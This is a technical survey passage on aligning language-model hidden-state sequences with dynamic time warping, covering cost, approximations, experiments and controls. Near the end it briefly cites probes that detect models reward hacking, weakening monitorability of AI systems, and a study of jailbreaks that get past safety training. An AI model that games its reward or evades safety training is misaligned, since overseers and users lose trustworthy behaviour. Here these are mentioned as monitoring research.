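Each value of D depends on three neighbours, so a GPU can't compute all the cells at once. It can compute all the cells on an anti-diagonal, where *i* + *j* is constant, in one step, because they depend only on the two previous anti-diagonals. Aligning two traces of 32,768 tokens takes 65,535 of these steps, one after another. The longest anti-diagonal has 32,768 cells, and the average has about half that many.

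Yang, Shaw and Tsai (2026), in *A Study of Parallelizable Alternatives to Dynamic Time Warping*, timed an exact version of dynamic time warping on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Aligning two sequences of 100,000 elements took 6.4 seconds, compared with 572.1 seconds for the librosa library on a single CPU thread. The time grows with the square of the length, so two traces of 32,768 tokens would take about 0.7 seconds on the GPU and 61 seconds with librosa. A faster CPU program in the same study would take about 26 seconds. Comparing all 499,500 pairs in a set of 1,000 such traces would take four days on the GPU and between five months and a year on a single CPU thread.

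By these estimates, the recurrence takes several times as long as filling the matrix, although it involves about 2,700 times fewer operations. The comparison is rough because the two estimates assume different hardware, and Yang and colleagues worked with musical features, which have about a dozen numbers per element. Their program computes each distance when the recurrence reaches it, which takes little computation for 12 numbers but much more for 4,096. It also uses steps that keep the slope of the alignment path between one half and two, so traces whose lengths differ by more than a factor of two would need a modified version.

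On one CPU thread, filling the distance matrix takes longer than finding the alignment. It takes about three minutes per pair at 50 billion operations per second, so published CPU timings on simple sequences underestimate the time for hidden states.

Shapira Weber and Freifeld (2026), in *SoftDTW-CUDA-Torch*, compared computing distances during the soft-DTW recurrence with filling the distance matrix first. With 64 numbers per element and sequences of 512 to 2,048 elements, computing distances during the recurrence was 9 to 15 times slower, and used about 40% less memory on the longest sequences. The slowdown would probably be worse with 4,096 numbers per element. Their library also launches a separate GPU program for each anti-diagonal of the matrix when sequences are long. If a launch takes 10 microseconds, 65,535 launches take 0.66 seconds, about as long as the whole recurrence in Yang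 and colleagues' program. Processing several pairs of sequences together reduces this overhead per pair, because one launch can handle the same anti-diagonal for all of them.

### What can be thrown away

Computing the DTW cost alone takes little memory. A program can compute each row of D from the row above, so it needs to store only two rows (262 KB at 32 bits). A GPU working along anti-diagonals stores three of them (393 KB). The program can also compute the cost matrix in strips of 1,024 rows (134 MB each), running the recurrence across each strip and keeping only the last row of D for the next.

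Recovering the path requires a record of which of three neighbours supplied the minimum at each cell. Two bits per cell are enough, for a total of 268 MB, which happens to equal the size of one trace's hidden states. Yang and colleagues calculate that a GPU with *G* gigabytes of memory can hold this record for sequences of up to about 65,536 × √*G* elements. A 24 GB card can therefore handle sequences of about 320,000 tokens, which is enough to find the path for one pair of ordinary reasoning traces.

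For longer sequences, Tralie and Dempsey (2020), in *Exact, Parallelizable Dynamic Time Warping Alignment with Linear Memory*, avoid the record altogether by repeatedly splitting the problem:

1. Run the recurrence forwards from the start as far as the middle anti-diagonals.
2. Run it backwards from the end until it meets them.
3. At each cell where they meet, add the two totals and subtract the local distance once, since both totals include it.
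4. The cell with the smallest result lies on the best path. Split both sequences there and repeat on each half.

Each round of splitting covers at most about half as many cells as the round before, so the total is at most about twice the original number. The path is still exact, and for two recordings of Wagner's *Das Rheingold*, each nearly two and a half hours long, memory for the accumulated costs fell from 542 GB to 8.6 MB.

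With hidden states, the method would also compute many of the 4,096-coordinate distances twice. Yang and colleagues found that Tralie and Dempsey's GPU program was only modestly faster than a good CPU program. The method is worth using for traces of a million tokens, where storing two bits per cell would take 250 GB, but not for traces of tens of thousands.

Training with soft-DTW takes more memory, because its backward pass normally needs the whole table. An earlier GPU program could only handle sequences of up to 1,024 elements, and it needed 8.3 GB for 32 pairs of 512-element sequences. Shapira Weber and Freifeld removed the length limit and cut the memory for that case to 0.26 GB, or 0.16 GB with a slower option that computes distances during the recurrence. Scaling up from their longest test gives about 29 GB for one pair of 32,768-token traces, or 17 GB with the slower option. One forward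 and backward pass would take at least 8.6 seconds on their GTX 1080, an old card. Their library can't yet compute the corrected divergence for sequences of unequal length, which is a serious limitation for comparing responses.

It is also possible to save only every 181st row and recompute the rows between when the backward pass reaches them. The saved rows and one recomputed block take up 47 MB, at the price of a second forward pass. (181 is the square root of 32,768, which balances the two.)

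### Could a better algorithm avoid the quadratic cost?

Doubling the length of both traces quadruples the work. Bringmann and Künnemann (2015), in *Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds for String Problems and Dynamic Time Warping*, gave a reason to think that no exact algorithm can do much better. They proved that if an algorithm could compute the DTW cost of any two sequences of *n* elements in time proportional to *n*¹·⁹⁹, or any other fixed power below 2, the strong exponential time hypothesis would be false. Roughly, the hypothesis is that no algorithm for deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula can do much better than trying every choice.

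The proof uses only sequences of single numbers, each of which is 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. It also covers hidden states, because a sequence of vectors can hold these numbers in one coordinate and zeros in the rest. A similar result rules out large speedups when one sequence is much shorter than the other.

In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, and with it the strong version, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the hypothesis's consequences could still be true, but there is now one less reason to believe them.

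Bringmann and Künnemann's proof of the DTW result also works from a weaker assumption, the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns two lists of *n* vectors made of zeros and ones, and the problem is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second never have a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about *n*² comparisons. *Dynamic Time Warping in the Low-Distance Regime* (2026) states the hypothesis as follows: no algorithm brings this down to a fixed power below 2, even when the vectors' length grows only in proportion to log *n*. The proof turns the two lists into two sequences whose DTW cost reveals the answer, so a fast algorithm for DTW would give a fast algorithm for the list problem.

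Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that this hypothesis remains open and that the new algorithms for logical formulas are not known to help with it. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives the same barrier for DTW from a different unproved assumption. But confidence in such assumptions should be lower than it was a year ago, because Chukhin also reports that another standard one, about finding three numbers that sum to zero, has been refuted by an algorithm whose running time grows as *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹².

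An improvement of that size to DTW would be very important in theory, but it would make almost no practical difference because, for *n* = 32,768, replacing *n*² with *n*¹·⁹⁹⁹² reduces the number of steps by less than 1%.

The barrier applies only to exact answers in the worst case, so particular inputs may be easier. For edit distance, a relative of DTW that counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, *Dynamic Time Warping in the Low-Distance Regime* cites an algorithm that takes time proportional to *n* + *k*² when two texts are at most *k* edits apart. This is fast when *k* is small, but two separate reasoning traces are unlikely to be that similar. For them, large savings come from restricting the path, simplifying the states or accepting an approximate answer.

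### Fewer cells, or cheaper ones

The table shows what three simplifications save for one pair of 32,768-token traces. Operations are those needed to fill the cost matrix.

| Method | Cells (millions) | Operations (billions) | States per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full comparison | 1,074 | 8,796 | 268 MB |
| Band of half-width 1,024 | 66 | 541 | 268 MB |
| Projection to 64 coordinates | 1,074 | 137 | 4.2 MB |
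| Blocks of 16 tokens | 4.2 | 34 | 16.8 MB |
| Blocks of 16 and 64 coordinates | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.26 MB |

The band reduces the number of cells by a factor of 16, but it excludes the correct path if one trace ever gets more than 1,024 tokens ahead of the other, which is only 3% of their length. The speedup on a GPU is less than 16 times because the GPU must still process 65,535 anti-diagonals in order. Each now has at most about 1,025 cells, so most of the GPU is idle unless it handles many pairs at once.

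Projection reduces the time needed to compute the distance for each cell but does not speed up the recurrence. The loss of accuracy depends on the choice of directions. Random directions need no training data, but projecting onto *k* of them adds a relative error of about √(2/*k*) to each squared distance, or about half that to the distance itself. This is 9% of the distance for 64 directions and 3% for 512. Distances between unrelated states may vary by only about 10% of their average, so a 9% error would be nearly as large as the differences DTW relies on. Principal components of standardised states avoid this random error, but they may drop a weak signal that separates one step from the next.

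Averaging blocks of 16 tokens saves the most because it shortens both traces, which reduces the number of cells by a factor of 16², or 256. At Yang and colleagues' CPU speeds, a single thread would run the recurrence for all 499,500 pairs in about 12.5 hours instead of at least five months, and a GPU could fill all the matrices in about three minutes. The alignment can then place a boundary only to within 16 tokens.

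That loss may be acceptable. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *FastDTW is approximate and Generally Slower than the Algorithm it Approximates*, doubt that comparing sequences of more than 1,000 elements is ever useful. They say most long sequences in a standard archive can be shortened by a factor of eight or more without significantly changing accuracy. They also argue against aligning two whole one-minute heart recordings with 98 and 103 beats, because DTW must match every beat. Extra steps in reasoning traces cause the same problem. But hidden states don't change smoothly as heart recordings do, so anyone using blocks should first check on a few pairs that token-level DTW gives roughly the same path.

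### Skipping hopeless pairs

A search for the traces most similar to a given one doesn't have to compute every DTW cost in full. It can skip pairs whose lower bound is already too high, as Lemire does, and it can also abandon a pair partway through. Accumulated costs never fall along a path, so once every cell in a row of D is above the best cost found so far, the final cost will be too.

According to Wu and Keogh, such shortcuts make exact DTW a hundred to a hundred thousand times faster when a task involves many comparisons. One search through a trillion data points for the best match to a 128-point pattern took 1.4 days. These results are for sequences of single numbers, and Yang and colleagues describe the bounds available for vectors as more limited in scope.

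For each position in one sequence, the usual bound takes the highest and lowest values of each coordinate in the other sequence inside the warping window, and counts only how far the first sequence lies outside that range. With a half-width of 1,024, the window covers 2,049 tokens. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, a hidden state would fall outside the range in only about 4 of its 4,096 coordinates, and only slightly. The bound would be around 1% of the typical distance, too low to rule anything out. Real hidden states are correlated, which would raise the bound, but from a very low level.

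Abandoning comparisons early may not save much computation either. If local distances average 80 along the best match and 90 along an unrelated pair, the unrelated pair's running total exceeds the best match's total distance only after about 89% of the work.

Projecting the hidden states onto principal components gives a more promising lower bound. Dropping components can't increase the Euclidean distance between two states, so the DTW distance computed from 64 components can't exceed the one computed from all 4,096 coordinates. If the 64-component distance is already too high, the pair can be ruled out without computing the full-dimensional matrix. Projection saves time only in filling the matrix, because the DTW recurrence still has to run on the projected states. None of these shortcuts helps with clustering or any other analysis that needs the DTW distances for all 499,500 pairs.

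### Coarse-to-fine search

FastDTW, a widely used approximation, repeatedly halves the length of both sequences and aligns the shortest versions. It then projects that path onto each longer version in turn, searching only within a chosen radius of the projected path for a better alignment. Its running time grows linearly with sequence length rather than quadratically.

Wu and Keogh found that FastDTW is nevertheless usually slower than exact DTW. They tested four combinations of short or long sequences (divided at about 1,000 elements) and little or much warping (divided at about 20% of the length), and exact DTW inside a warping window was faster in three. For two versions of a four-minute song, with 24,000 elements each, exact DTW took 45.6 milliseconds with a window of 0.83% of the length. FastDTW took 238.2 milliseconds with a radius of 10 and 350.9 with a radius of 40.

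FastDTW was faster than unrestricted DTW only on long sequences with much warping. With a radius of 40, it matched unrestricted DTW's speed at 400 elements and was faster on longer sequences. Wu and Keogh know of no practical use for such comparisons. Comparing long reasoning traces could be one, because a model may generate thousands of extra tokens on an early step.

The length at which FastDTW becomes as fast as exact DTW depends heavily on the programs and settings. In Yang and colleagues' single-thread tests, exact DTW was faster at 20,000 elements (9.6 seconds against 13.8) but slower at 50,000 (60.6 against 34.6), so the two would take about the same time at 32,768. FastDTW would have a larger advantage with hidden states on a CPU, because distances between hidden states are slow to compute and FastDTW computes far fewer of them. But exact DTW on a GPU would be much faster than either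 method on a CPU.

FastDTW's errors can also be very large. Wu and Keogh built two sequences with an exact DTW cost of 0.02, for which FastDTW with a radius of 20 returned 31.24. Averaging flattened the features that determined the correct alignment and left a tiny one that pulled the path in the wrong direction, so the correct path lay outside the radius at every finer level. Because they designed the example to make FastDTW fail, it isn't evidence of how often such errors occur. In a less artificial case, researchers who had used FastDTW to recognise gestures switched to Wu and Keogh's exact program. It ran about 24 times faster, and accuracy rose from 77.4% to 82.1%.

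Approximations may be riskier when the two sequences match poorly, as separate reasoning traces often will. Yang and colleagues tested an approximation that cuts one recording into 32 fragments and aligns each fragment with the other recording. With light background noise, it misplaced 21.6% of musical beats by more than a tenth of a second, compared with 19.6% for exact DTW. With heavy noise, the approximation misplaced 49.8% and exact DTW 41.7%.

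If a researcher needs token-level matches but the collection is too large for exact DTW, they can first align blocks of 16 tokens, then run DTW on single tokens within 256 tokens of the coarse path. This computes about 21 million cells per pair, about 50 times fewer than the full table. To check whether the band was too narrow, they can repeat the second stage within 512 tokens of the coarse path. They should also run exact DTW on a few dozen pairs, which takes about a second per pair on a GPU, to measure how often the two-stage method finds a different path.

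## What have experiments on hidden states found?

DTW returns a path between any two sequences of vectors, even unrelated ones, so only experiments can show whether its paths between hidden-state sequences are meaningful. Few researchers have run such experiments. In their distillation experiments, Vu and colleagues aligned the hidden states of two models given the same text, a case where software can compute the alignment exactly from the characters.

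Most papers from 2026 that combine DTW with language models apply it to sequences other than hidden states. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label each reasoning step with one of 11 kinds of value, then ran DTW on the labels to measure how much a user's stored personal details changed a chatbot's reasoning. Ji and colleagues used DTW on embeddings of short text descriptions to choose worked examples, which led to better average results than other selection methods on four benchmarks with three models. Both papers support flexible matching of sequences derived from text, but neither is evidence about hidden states.

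### Speech and text versions of one prompt

Some language models accept spoken questions by turning the recording into a sequence of vectors, called frames, which pass through the same layers as text tokens. A spoken question usually has more frames than its written version has tokens, and models tend to answer it less accurately. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% on BBH, a set of reasoning questions, when the questions were text and 59.9% when they were speech.

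Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, measured how similar the two versions of a question become inside such models. First they had to find out which frames belong to which token:

1. They took the question's hidden states at one layer, the base layer, and computed the cosine similarity between every frame and every token.
2. DTW found the best ordered path through this table.
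3. They averaged the frames matched to each token, which left one speech vector and one text vector per token.
4. They froze this matching and reused it for every combination of a speech layer and a text layer.

Keeping the same path makes the layers easier to compare. If DTW computed a new path for every combination, similarity could rise at some layers simply because the new path fit better there.

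Their measure of similarity was linear CKA, which compares patterns instead of positions. For each version, take the table of dot products between all pairs of tokens and centre it, meaning that every row and column then averages zero. Call the two centred tables *K* and *L*. Then

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / (√Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² √Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

CKA is high when tokens that resemble each other in the speech version also resemble each other in the text version. It can also be high for unrelated data. Two tables of random numbers, each with 50 tokens and 4,096 coordinates per token, have a CKA of about 0.99 because each token resembles only itself in both tables. Raw CKA values therefore mean little without a baseline.

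In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, similarity was low in the early layers and high across a broad band of middle layers. Hsu and colleagues argue that an uninformative path could only lower the similarity towards that of shuffled tokens, so it could not have created this band. But DTW fitted the path to the states at the base layer, which was layer 10 for one set of questions and layer 20 for the other. Both layers lie inside the band, so the path favored the middle layers.

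A sweep over other settings partly addresses this worry. It used 100 questions from each set and covered base layers 0, 5, 10 and 20, each with cosine distance and with Euclidean distance on standardised states. Each setting gave a best-matching text layer for every speech layer. A straight line fitted to these matches explained at most 75% of the variation with base layer 0 and at least 80% with every other base layer, for both distances and both sets of questions. Layer 5 lies below the band in Qwen2.5-Omni, so the pattern does not require a path fitted inside the band. Layer 0 is probably less reliable because its speech vectors have not yet passed through any of the layers that the two versions share.

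They also repeated every setting with a Sakoe–Chiba band of width 64, which changed neither this figure nor a second summary of the layer matching. This is probably because synthetic speech moves through a text at a nearly steady pace, so the path stays well inside the band. But both summaries describe which layers match, so small changes in the token matching could have gone unnoticed. This result doesn't justify using a width of 64 on reasoning traces, where one response may be thousands of tokens ahead of the other.

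As a baseline, Hsu and colleagues shuffled the text positions in 20 ways and recomputed everything with the shuffled matching. They used one frame per token instead of an average. The table shows how much higher the similarity was in the middle layers than in the early layers, first after subtracting the shuffled baseline and then after subtracting a baseline made from wrong questions.

| Model and questions | Excess over shuffled positions (95% interval) | Excess over wrong questions |
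|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SpeechMMLU | 0.095 (0.087 to 0.103) | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, BBH | 0.098 (0.093 to 0.104) | 0.008 |
| MiniCPM-o, SpeechMMLU | 0.134 (0.125 to 0.144) | 0.052 |
| MiniCPM-o, BBH | 0.092 (0.084 to 0.099) | −0.003 |

The band was also 5 to 8 layers wider than when positions were shuffled. All these intervals are far from zero, so the order of the matched tokens matters.

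The wrong-question baseline, which uses CKA instead of DTW, gives a much weaker result. Hsu and colleagues took the last hidden state for each of 100 questions and computed CKA across the questions, first with each recording paired with its own text and then with the text of another question from the same category or subject. Because this compares questions instead of tokens, the sizes in the two columns are not directly comparable, but only one of the four combinations met all of their criteria. Shuffling destroys everything that depends on order, including any gradual drift that all texts share. Running DTW between each recording and the text of a different question would preserve that drift and show how much of the first column comes from it.

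The study applied DTW to a nearly ideal case. The recording contains the prompt's words in the same order, with nothing added or left out, so DTW's assumptions hold by design. They may not hold for two generated responses. In this setting, one could also test the token matching directly by comparing the DTW path with the start and end times of each word in the recording, which can be measured.

Similar hidden states for speech and text did not guarantee equally accurate answers. Qwen2-Audio had no clear band, yet its accuracy on BBH was only 2.2 points lower for speech than for text, while Qwen2.5-Omni had a clear band and lost 12.8 points. The gap in Qwen2.5-Omni opened in its last six layers. On questions that the model got right from only speech or only text, those layers favoured the right answer more strongly for the version it got right. Making the states more alike could also reduce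 accuracy, which fell from 62.3% to 46.8% when the researchers shifted and scaled the speech states at the input layer to match the text states' means and standard deviations. A low DTW cost between two hidden-state sequences is therefore weak evidence that the model will behave the same way on both.

### Responses that start out identical

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) applied DTW to the hidden states of generated responses. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers and 1,536 coordinates per state. They added a tiny random vector to a prompt's embeddings and compared the model's response with its responses to other slightly altered versions of the same prompt. The model always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling caused none of the differences between responses.

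They tracked the distance between two responses with several measures. Cosine distance compared states at the same position. DTW, the discrete Fréchet distance and the Hausdorff distance compared short stretches of states. The Hausdorff distance ignores order and is the largest distance from any state in either stretch to the nearest state in the other.

The stretches came from windows that moved along both responses together. The main analysis used windows of 16 tokens, and windows of 8 and 32 gave similar results. Within a 16-token window, DTW can match tokens at most 15 positions apart. It can handle an extra phrase, but if one response's restatement of the question is 40 tokens longer than the other's, the corresponding tokens after it never share a window. The experiment therefore tests DTW as a local distance, not its ability to align whole responses.

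About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first the two responses had identical text, and the distance between their hidden states was small and sometimes shrank. Then the model chose a different token in one of them, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off. Warping adds little in either phase. While the text is identical, the correct matching is token 1 with token 1, token 2 with token 2 and so on. After the split, the responses may have no corresponding steps to match.

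Jaca and colleagues report that the measures gave consistent results, but they judged this from plots of example pairs and give no figure for the agreement. Agreement on the overall shape was almost certain, because any reasonable distance is small while two texts are identical and larger once they differ. On hidden states, though, some measures rose gradually and others jumped at the first different token.

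The definitions alone can produce such a difference. Suppose matched states are identical before the split and 5 apart after it. The Fréchet distance is 5 as soon as a 16-token window includes one changed token, and stays there. The DTW cost also starts at 5 but rises to 80 as the window fills with changed tokens. A gradual rise in a windowed DTW cost therefore does not show that the hidden states drifted apart gradually.

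With windows of one token, the distance between responses fluctuated strongly from token to token. Larger windows smoothed the curve, and embeddings of whole sentences gave smooth curves without windows. Jaca and colleagues conclude that a single hidden state mainly holds information about its own token and that distances between single states often correlate poorly with differences in meaning.

The evidence for the first conclusion is indirect. A one-token window compares states at the same position, and after the split those positions usually hold unrelated words, so the distances would fluctuate even if every state also held a good summary of the text so far. The second conclusion matters more for DTW, which fills its cost matrix with distances between single states. It is another reason to average short blocks of tokens before alignment.

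They also compared each response with itself by computing the distance between every pair of its states and marking the closest 3% or 5% of pairs. In the first layer, the marks were mostly isolated points. In the last layer, they formed short diagonal lines where one passage ran parallel to another, and blocks where the response stayed on one subject for a while. When the model wrote lists or repeated a template, the marks formed stripes and grids.

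Such grids suggest that DTW could misalign lists. If every item in a list follows the same template, the third item in one response may be about as close to the second item in the other response as to the third. The path can then shift by a whole item with almost no change in the DTW distance, so the distance would not reveal the error.

### Wordless reasoning against written reasoning

The closest published case to aligning two different solutions is *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026), in which Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues trained models to do the first part of their reasoning without words. In each of these latent steps, a small added layer predicts a change to the previous input vector, and the changed vector becomes the model's next input. After a fixed number of steps, usually ten in their analysis, the model continues in ordinary text.

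To see how far the reasoning had got, Kumar and colleagues aligned the latent steps with a written reasoning trace for the same problem. They ran the written trace through the same model, so both sequences of final-layer hidden states lay in the same space. For *r* latent steps and a trace of *m* tokens, they looked for positions *j*₁ ≤ *j*₂ ≤ … ≤ *j*ᵣ that minimise

Σₖ (1 − cos(latent state *k*, written state *j*ₖ))

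This method is related to DTW but has looser rules. Each latent step is matched to exactly one written token, several steps can match the same token, and the alignment can skip any number of tokens without penalty, at the ends or in the middle. With only ten states and a trace of hundreds or thousands of tokens, a great many alignments are possible.

The table shows how far through the written trace the last latent step fell, on average, for right and wrong answers.

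| Problems | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| MATH500 | 81.0% | 70.9% |
| SVAMP | 89.2% | 85.2% |

Chance alone would also give high percentages. If one picks ten positions at random and sorts them, the last falls 10/11 of the way through on average, or 91%. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that the alignment forces the positions to increase, so the increase is not evidence that the reasoning advanced.

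The evidence is a difference between right and wrong answers. Across 2,119 problems, a final position one standard deviation later was associated with 31% higher odds of a right answer (95% interval 21% to 45%). The analysis controlled for the set of problems, the number of latent steps and two measures of how close the matched vectors were, but not for the length of the written trace. Harder problems tend to have longer traces and more wrong answers, so length could account for part of the association. Aligning the latent steps with traces for other problems would show how much of the difference depends on content.

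The model's latent input vectors were almost perpendicular to the embeddings of the written tokens matched to them, with a cosine distance of 0.98 to 0.99. This means the alignment does not simply pair identical words, which is encouraging, but randomly chosen matches would give similar distances.

Two results that don't involve alignment are better evidence that the latent steps are useful. On MATH500, a model using a moderate number of latent steps took a median of roughly 350 steps to reach a right answer, compared with about 2,000 for a model that wrote out all its reasoning. On a sample of 300 problems, replacing the learned directions with random ones of the same size lowered accuracy by 19.3 percentage points.

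### Activations injected in a warped order

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used DTW to decide when to copy hidden states from one run of a model into another. The models they studied take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements of a robot arm. They recorded a model's hidden states during one task, then overwrote its states at two layers with the recorded ones, step by step, as it attempted a second task. They call it an override when the arm then moves more like it did in the first task than in the second. This happened in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts with the model π0.5.

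Copying each step's state into the same-numbered step of the other task assumes that both tasks reach the same stage at the same step. To test whether this mattered, they ran DTW on the arm's positions in the two tasks and injected the recorded states in the order given by the warping path. As a control, they injected the same states in shuffled order. Each figure in the table is the share of 54 attempts in which an override occurred. The right-hand column gives the range over three copies of π0.5 that they had fine-tuned on different amounts of data.

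| Order of injected states | Original π0.5 | Three fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| By step number | 100% | 98.1–100% |
| By DTW on arm positions | 94.4% | 66.7–68.5% |
| Shuffled | 87.0% | 70.4–72.2% |
| No injection | 0% | 1.9–5.6% |

In their main text, Grant and colleagues cite only the 94.4%, as a sign that the effect survives alignment. But for five of the nine pairs of tasks, DTW left the order of steps unchanged, so 30 of the 54 attempts repeated the injection by step number. If all 30 were overrides, as they were with injection by step number, then so were 21 of the other 24, or 87.5%, which is almost identical to the figure for shuffling.

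In the fine-tuned copies, DTW changed about 70% of the injected steps, which was no better than shuffling. The two differed by only one to three attempts out of 54. A separate table in the paper lists 70.4% to 83.3% for shuffled injection into the same three copies, which would put DTW slightly further behind. With so few attempts, DTW and shuffling would have to differ by about 17 points for the gap to stand out from chance. The gap of about 30 points between DTW and injection by step number is far too large to be due to chance.

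Shuffled states still redirected the arm in most attempts, so much of the information in them must be about which task to do rather than the current point in the task. The information that did depend on timing worked best in its original order, and DTW failed to preserve that information.

This failure may be due more to the experiment than to DTW. The two runs were different tasks, so there may have been no true correspondence between them. Also, the model outputs changes in the arm's position, so if a path matches one recorded step to three new ones, the arm may make the same movement three times and end up in the wrong place. Finally, the usual override score compares movements with those of the first task at the same step number. If Grant and colleagues scored the reordered runs this way, any change in timing, even a helpful one, would lower the score.

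The test ran DTW on arm positions and then used the resulting path to reorder activations, so it also didn't measure how well DTW aligns hidden states. The equivalent for language models would be to align two responses by their text and then swap their hidden states according to that alignment. The robot test does show that an alignment that fits one signal can be useless for another, which nobody would have noticed without the shuffled control.

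### Controls

Shuffling the tokens gives a different baseline depending on whether DTW runs again afterwards. Hsu and colleagues permuted the tokens but kept the original path. The alternative is to run DTW again on the permuted sequence, which finds the lowest-cost path for that order. In the earlier example, (1, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 4, 4) have a DTW cost of 1. Across the 11 other orders of the second sequence, the average cost is 5.9 with the original path and 4.9 when DTW runs again for each order. The second baseline is fairer because DTW also minimized the cost for the real pair.

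Either kind of shuffling also destroys the progress signal that Rufail and colleagues found. Beating a shuffled control therefore shows that order matters, but not that the matched steps correspond to each other.

**Unrelated pairs** use responses to other questions, in their original order, which keeps that signal. The questions should be of the same kind, as in Hsu and colleagues' wrong-question pairings. Otherwise, the comparison will mostly measure a difference in subject or format.

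It also helps to measure how much responses to the same prompt differ between runs. Fang and colleagues used this difference as the baseline for every change in reasoning. Adding meaningless filler or punctuation to the prompt raised the DTW distance between label sequences by 11.3% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.0% in Qwen3-4B, but neither increase was statistically significant. Adding a major life event, such as a bereavement, raised it by 77.8% and 23.2%, respectively. A study of hidden states could run the same two checks, using one change that should have no effect and one that should have a large effect.

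Fang and colleagues also compared DTW with a second measure of their own. The two ranked 14 conditions almost identically, with correlations of 0.985 and 0.937. But the second measure used the same labels, and half of it was an edit distance, which is closely related to DTW. The agreement shows that the ranking does not depend on the details of DTW, but it could not reveal a fault in the labels. Similarly, two distances computed from the same hidden states would both be affected by any faults in those states.

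Grant and colleagues used DTW to check whether the path of the redirected arm was closer to the first task or the second, dividing each DTW cost by the number of matched pairs. In two sets of short tasks, the path was closer to the first task in 90.7% and 86.4% of attempts. In a set of long tasks the figure was only 45.8%, although the direction of movement still favoured the first task in 95.8%. They attributed the low figure to length, because the injection often cut the attempt short, which made its path look more like the shorter of the two it was compared with. If they are right, dividing by the number of matched pairs did not remove the effect of length.

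Length can also confound comparisons between responses, so the unrelated pairs should have nearly the same two lengths as the real pair. If a study makes a claim about correctness, its correct and incorrect responses should also have similar lengths.

**Planted warps.** None of these baselines shows that a particular match is correct. To check that, a researcher has to build pairs of sequences whose correct alignment is known. The simplest way is to copy a hidden-state sequence and change its timing. For example, repeating the first 20 rows of a 100-row table so that each appears four times gives a 160-row copy. Row 20 of the original then belongs with rows 77 to 80 of the copy, but linear stretching pairs it with row 32.

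DTW solves this test perfectly because each row has exact copies, and adding random noise barely makes it harder. With 4,096 independent, standardised coordinates and noise three times as large as the states, a row's copy is still about eight standard deviations closer, in squared distance, than an unrelated row. A method that passes such a test can still fail on real responses, where the differences between matching states are not random.

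A better test builds the warp into the text. It uses a worked solution and a second version with the same steps in different words, some of them much longer. The model processes both versions, and the score is the number of tokens DTW matches to the right step. The invented responses to 17 × 24 are one such pair. Linear stretching places only 17 of the short response's 40 tokens in the right step, so DTW would have to do clearly better. Other versions can leave out a step or swap two, to show how DTW behaves when its assumptions fail.

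The pattern of passes and failures narrows down what a matching rests on:

| Real pairs do better than | But no better than | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | Unrelated responses | A shared signal of progress or a common format |
| Unrelated responses | Shuffled order | Shared subject or vocabulary, whatever the order |
| Both | Linear stretching | The same steps at a similar pace, so warping adds nothing |

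In all these comparisons, the sample size is the number of questions, not the number of tokens. Comparing two 1,000-token responses gives a million local distances but only one independent pair. Hsu and colleagues therefore computed their intervals by resampling whole questions 10,000 times.

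## What can the alignment be used for, and do simpler measures do as well?

Once DTW has matched the tokens of different responses, a researcher can transfer scores or labels from one response to another, or merge many responses into one average. Errors in the alignment affect each of these uses, and most can also be attempted with a method that needs no alignment.

### Comparing a probe's score at matched points

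Probes can read safety-relevant properties from hidden states. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is earning its reward by cheating. The need for such tools is growing because several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

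A probe gives one score per token. Suppose a probe for uncertainty reads 0.2 whenever a model restates 17 × 24 and 0.6 whenever it adds 340 and 68. At token 30, the 40-token response scores 0.6 and the 100-token response 0.2, but only because the long one is still on its preamble. DTW can remove this false difference:

1. Run the probe on every row of both hidden-state sequences.
2. Remove the probe's direction from all the rows and run DTW on what remains.
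3. For each token of the short response, average the scores of its partners in the long one.
4. Subtract the two scores.

If the path is right, it pairs token 30 with tokens between 79 and 92, and the difference is zero. Without step 2, DTW would tend to pair high scores with high scores, which hides the differences the researcher is looking for. A single direction has little influence on the path when the hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, but it can have a lot when they are reduced to a few dozen principal components.

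Sometimes the main finding is when a change occurs. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracked a refusal signal, computed from the model's next-token scores, through responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and attack, the signal moved as expected with a refusal direction in the hidden states. Refusal usually took over early when a jailbreak failed, but it took over late or not at all when one succeeded. Comparing responses at matched points could hide that delay, so the results should include the matched tokens' difference in position as well as in score.

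A refusal and a compliant answer also have few steps in common, so DTW has little to match. It is better suited to comparing two responses that carry out the same task, one honestly and one with a shortcut. Even then, the highest score in each response may be enough to tell them apart without alignment.

### Carrying labels to a new response

Suppose someone has labelled the five steps in the short response to 17 × 24. Each token of the long response then gets the label of its partner in the short response, or the most common label if it has several partners. If the path is correct, all 45 tokens of the long preamble are matched to the six restatement tokens and labelled as restatement. If the path leaves the preamble ten tokens too late, ten tokens of the first multiplication are also labelled as restatement.

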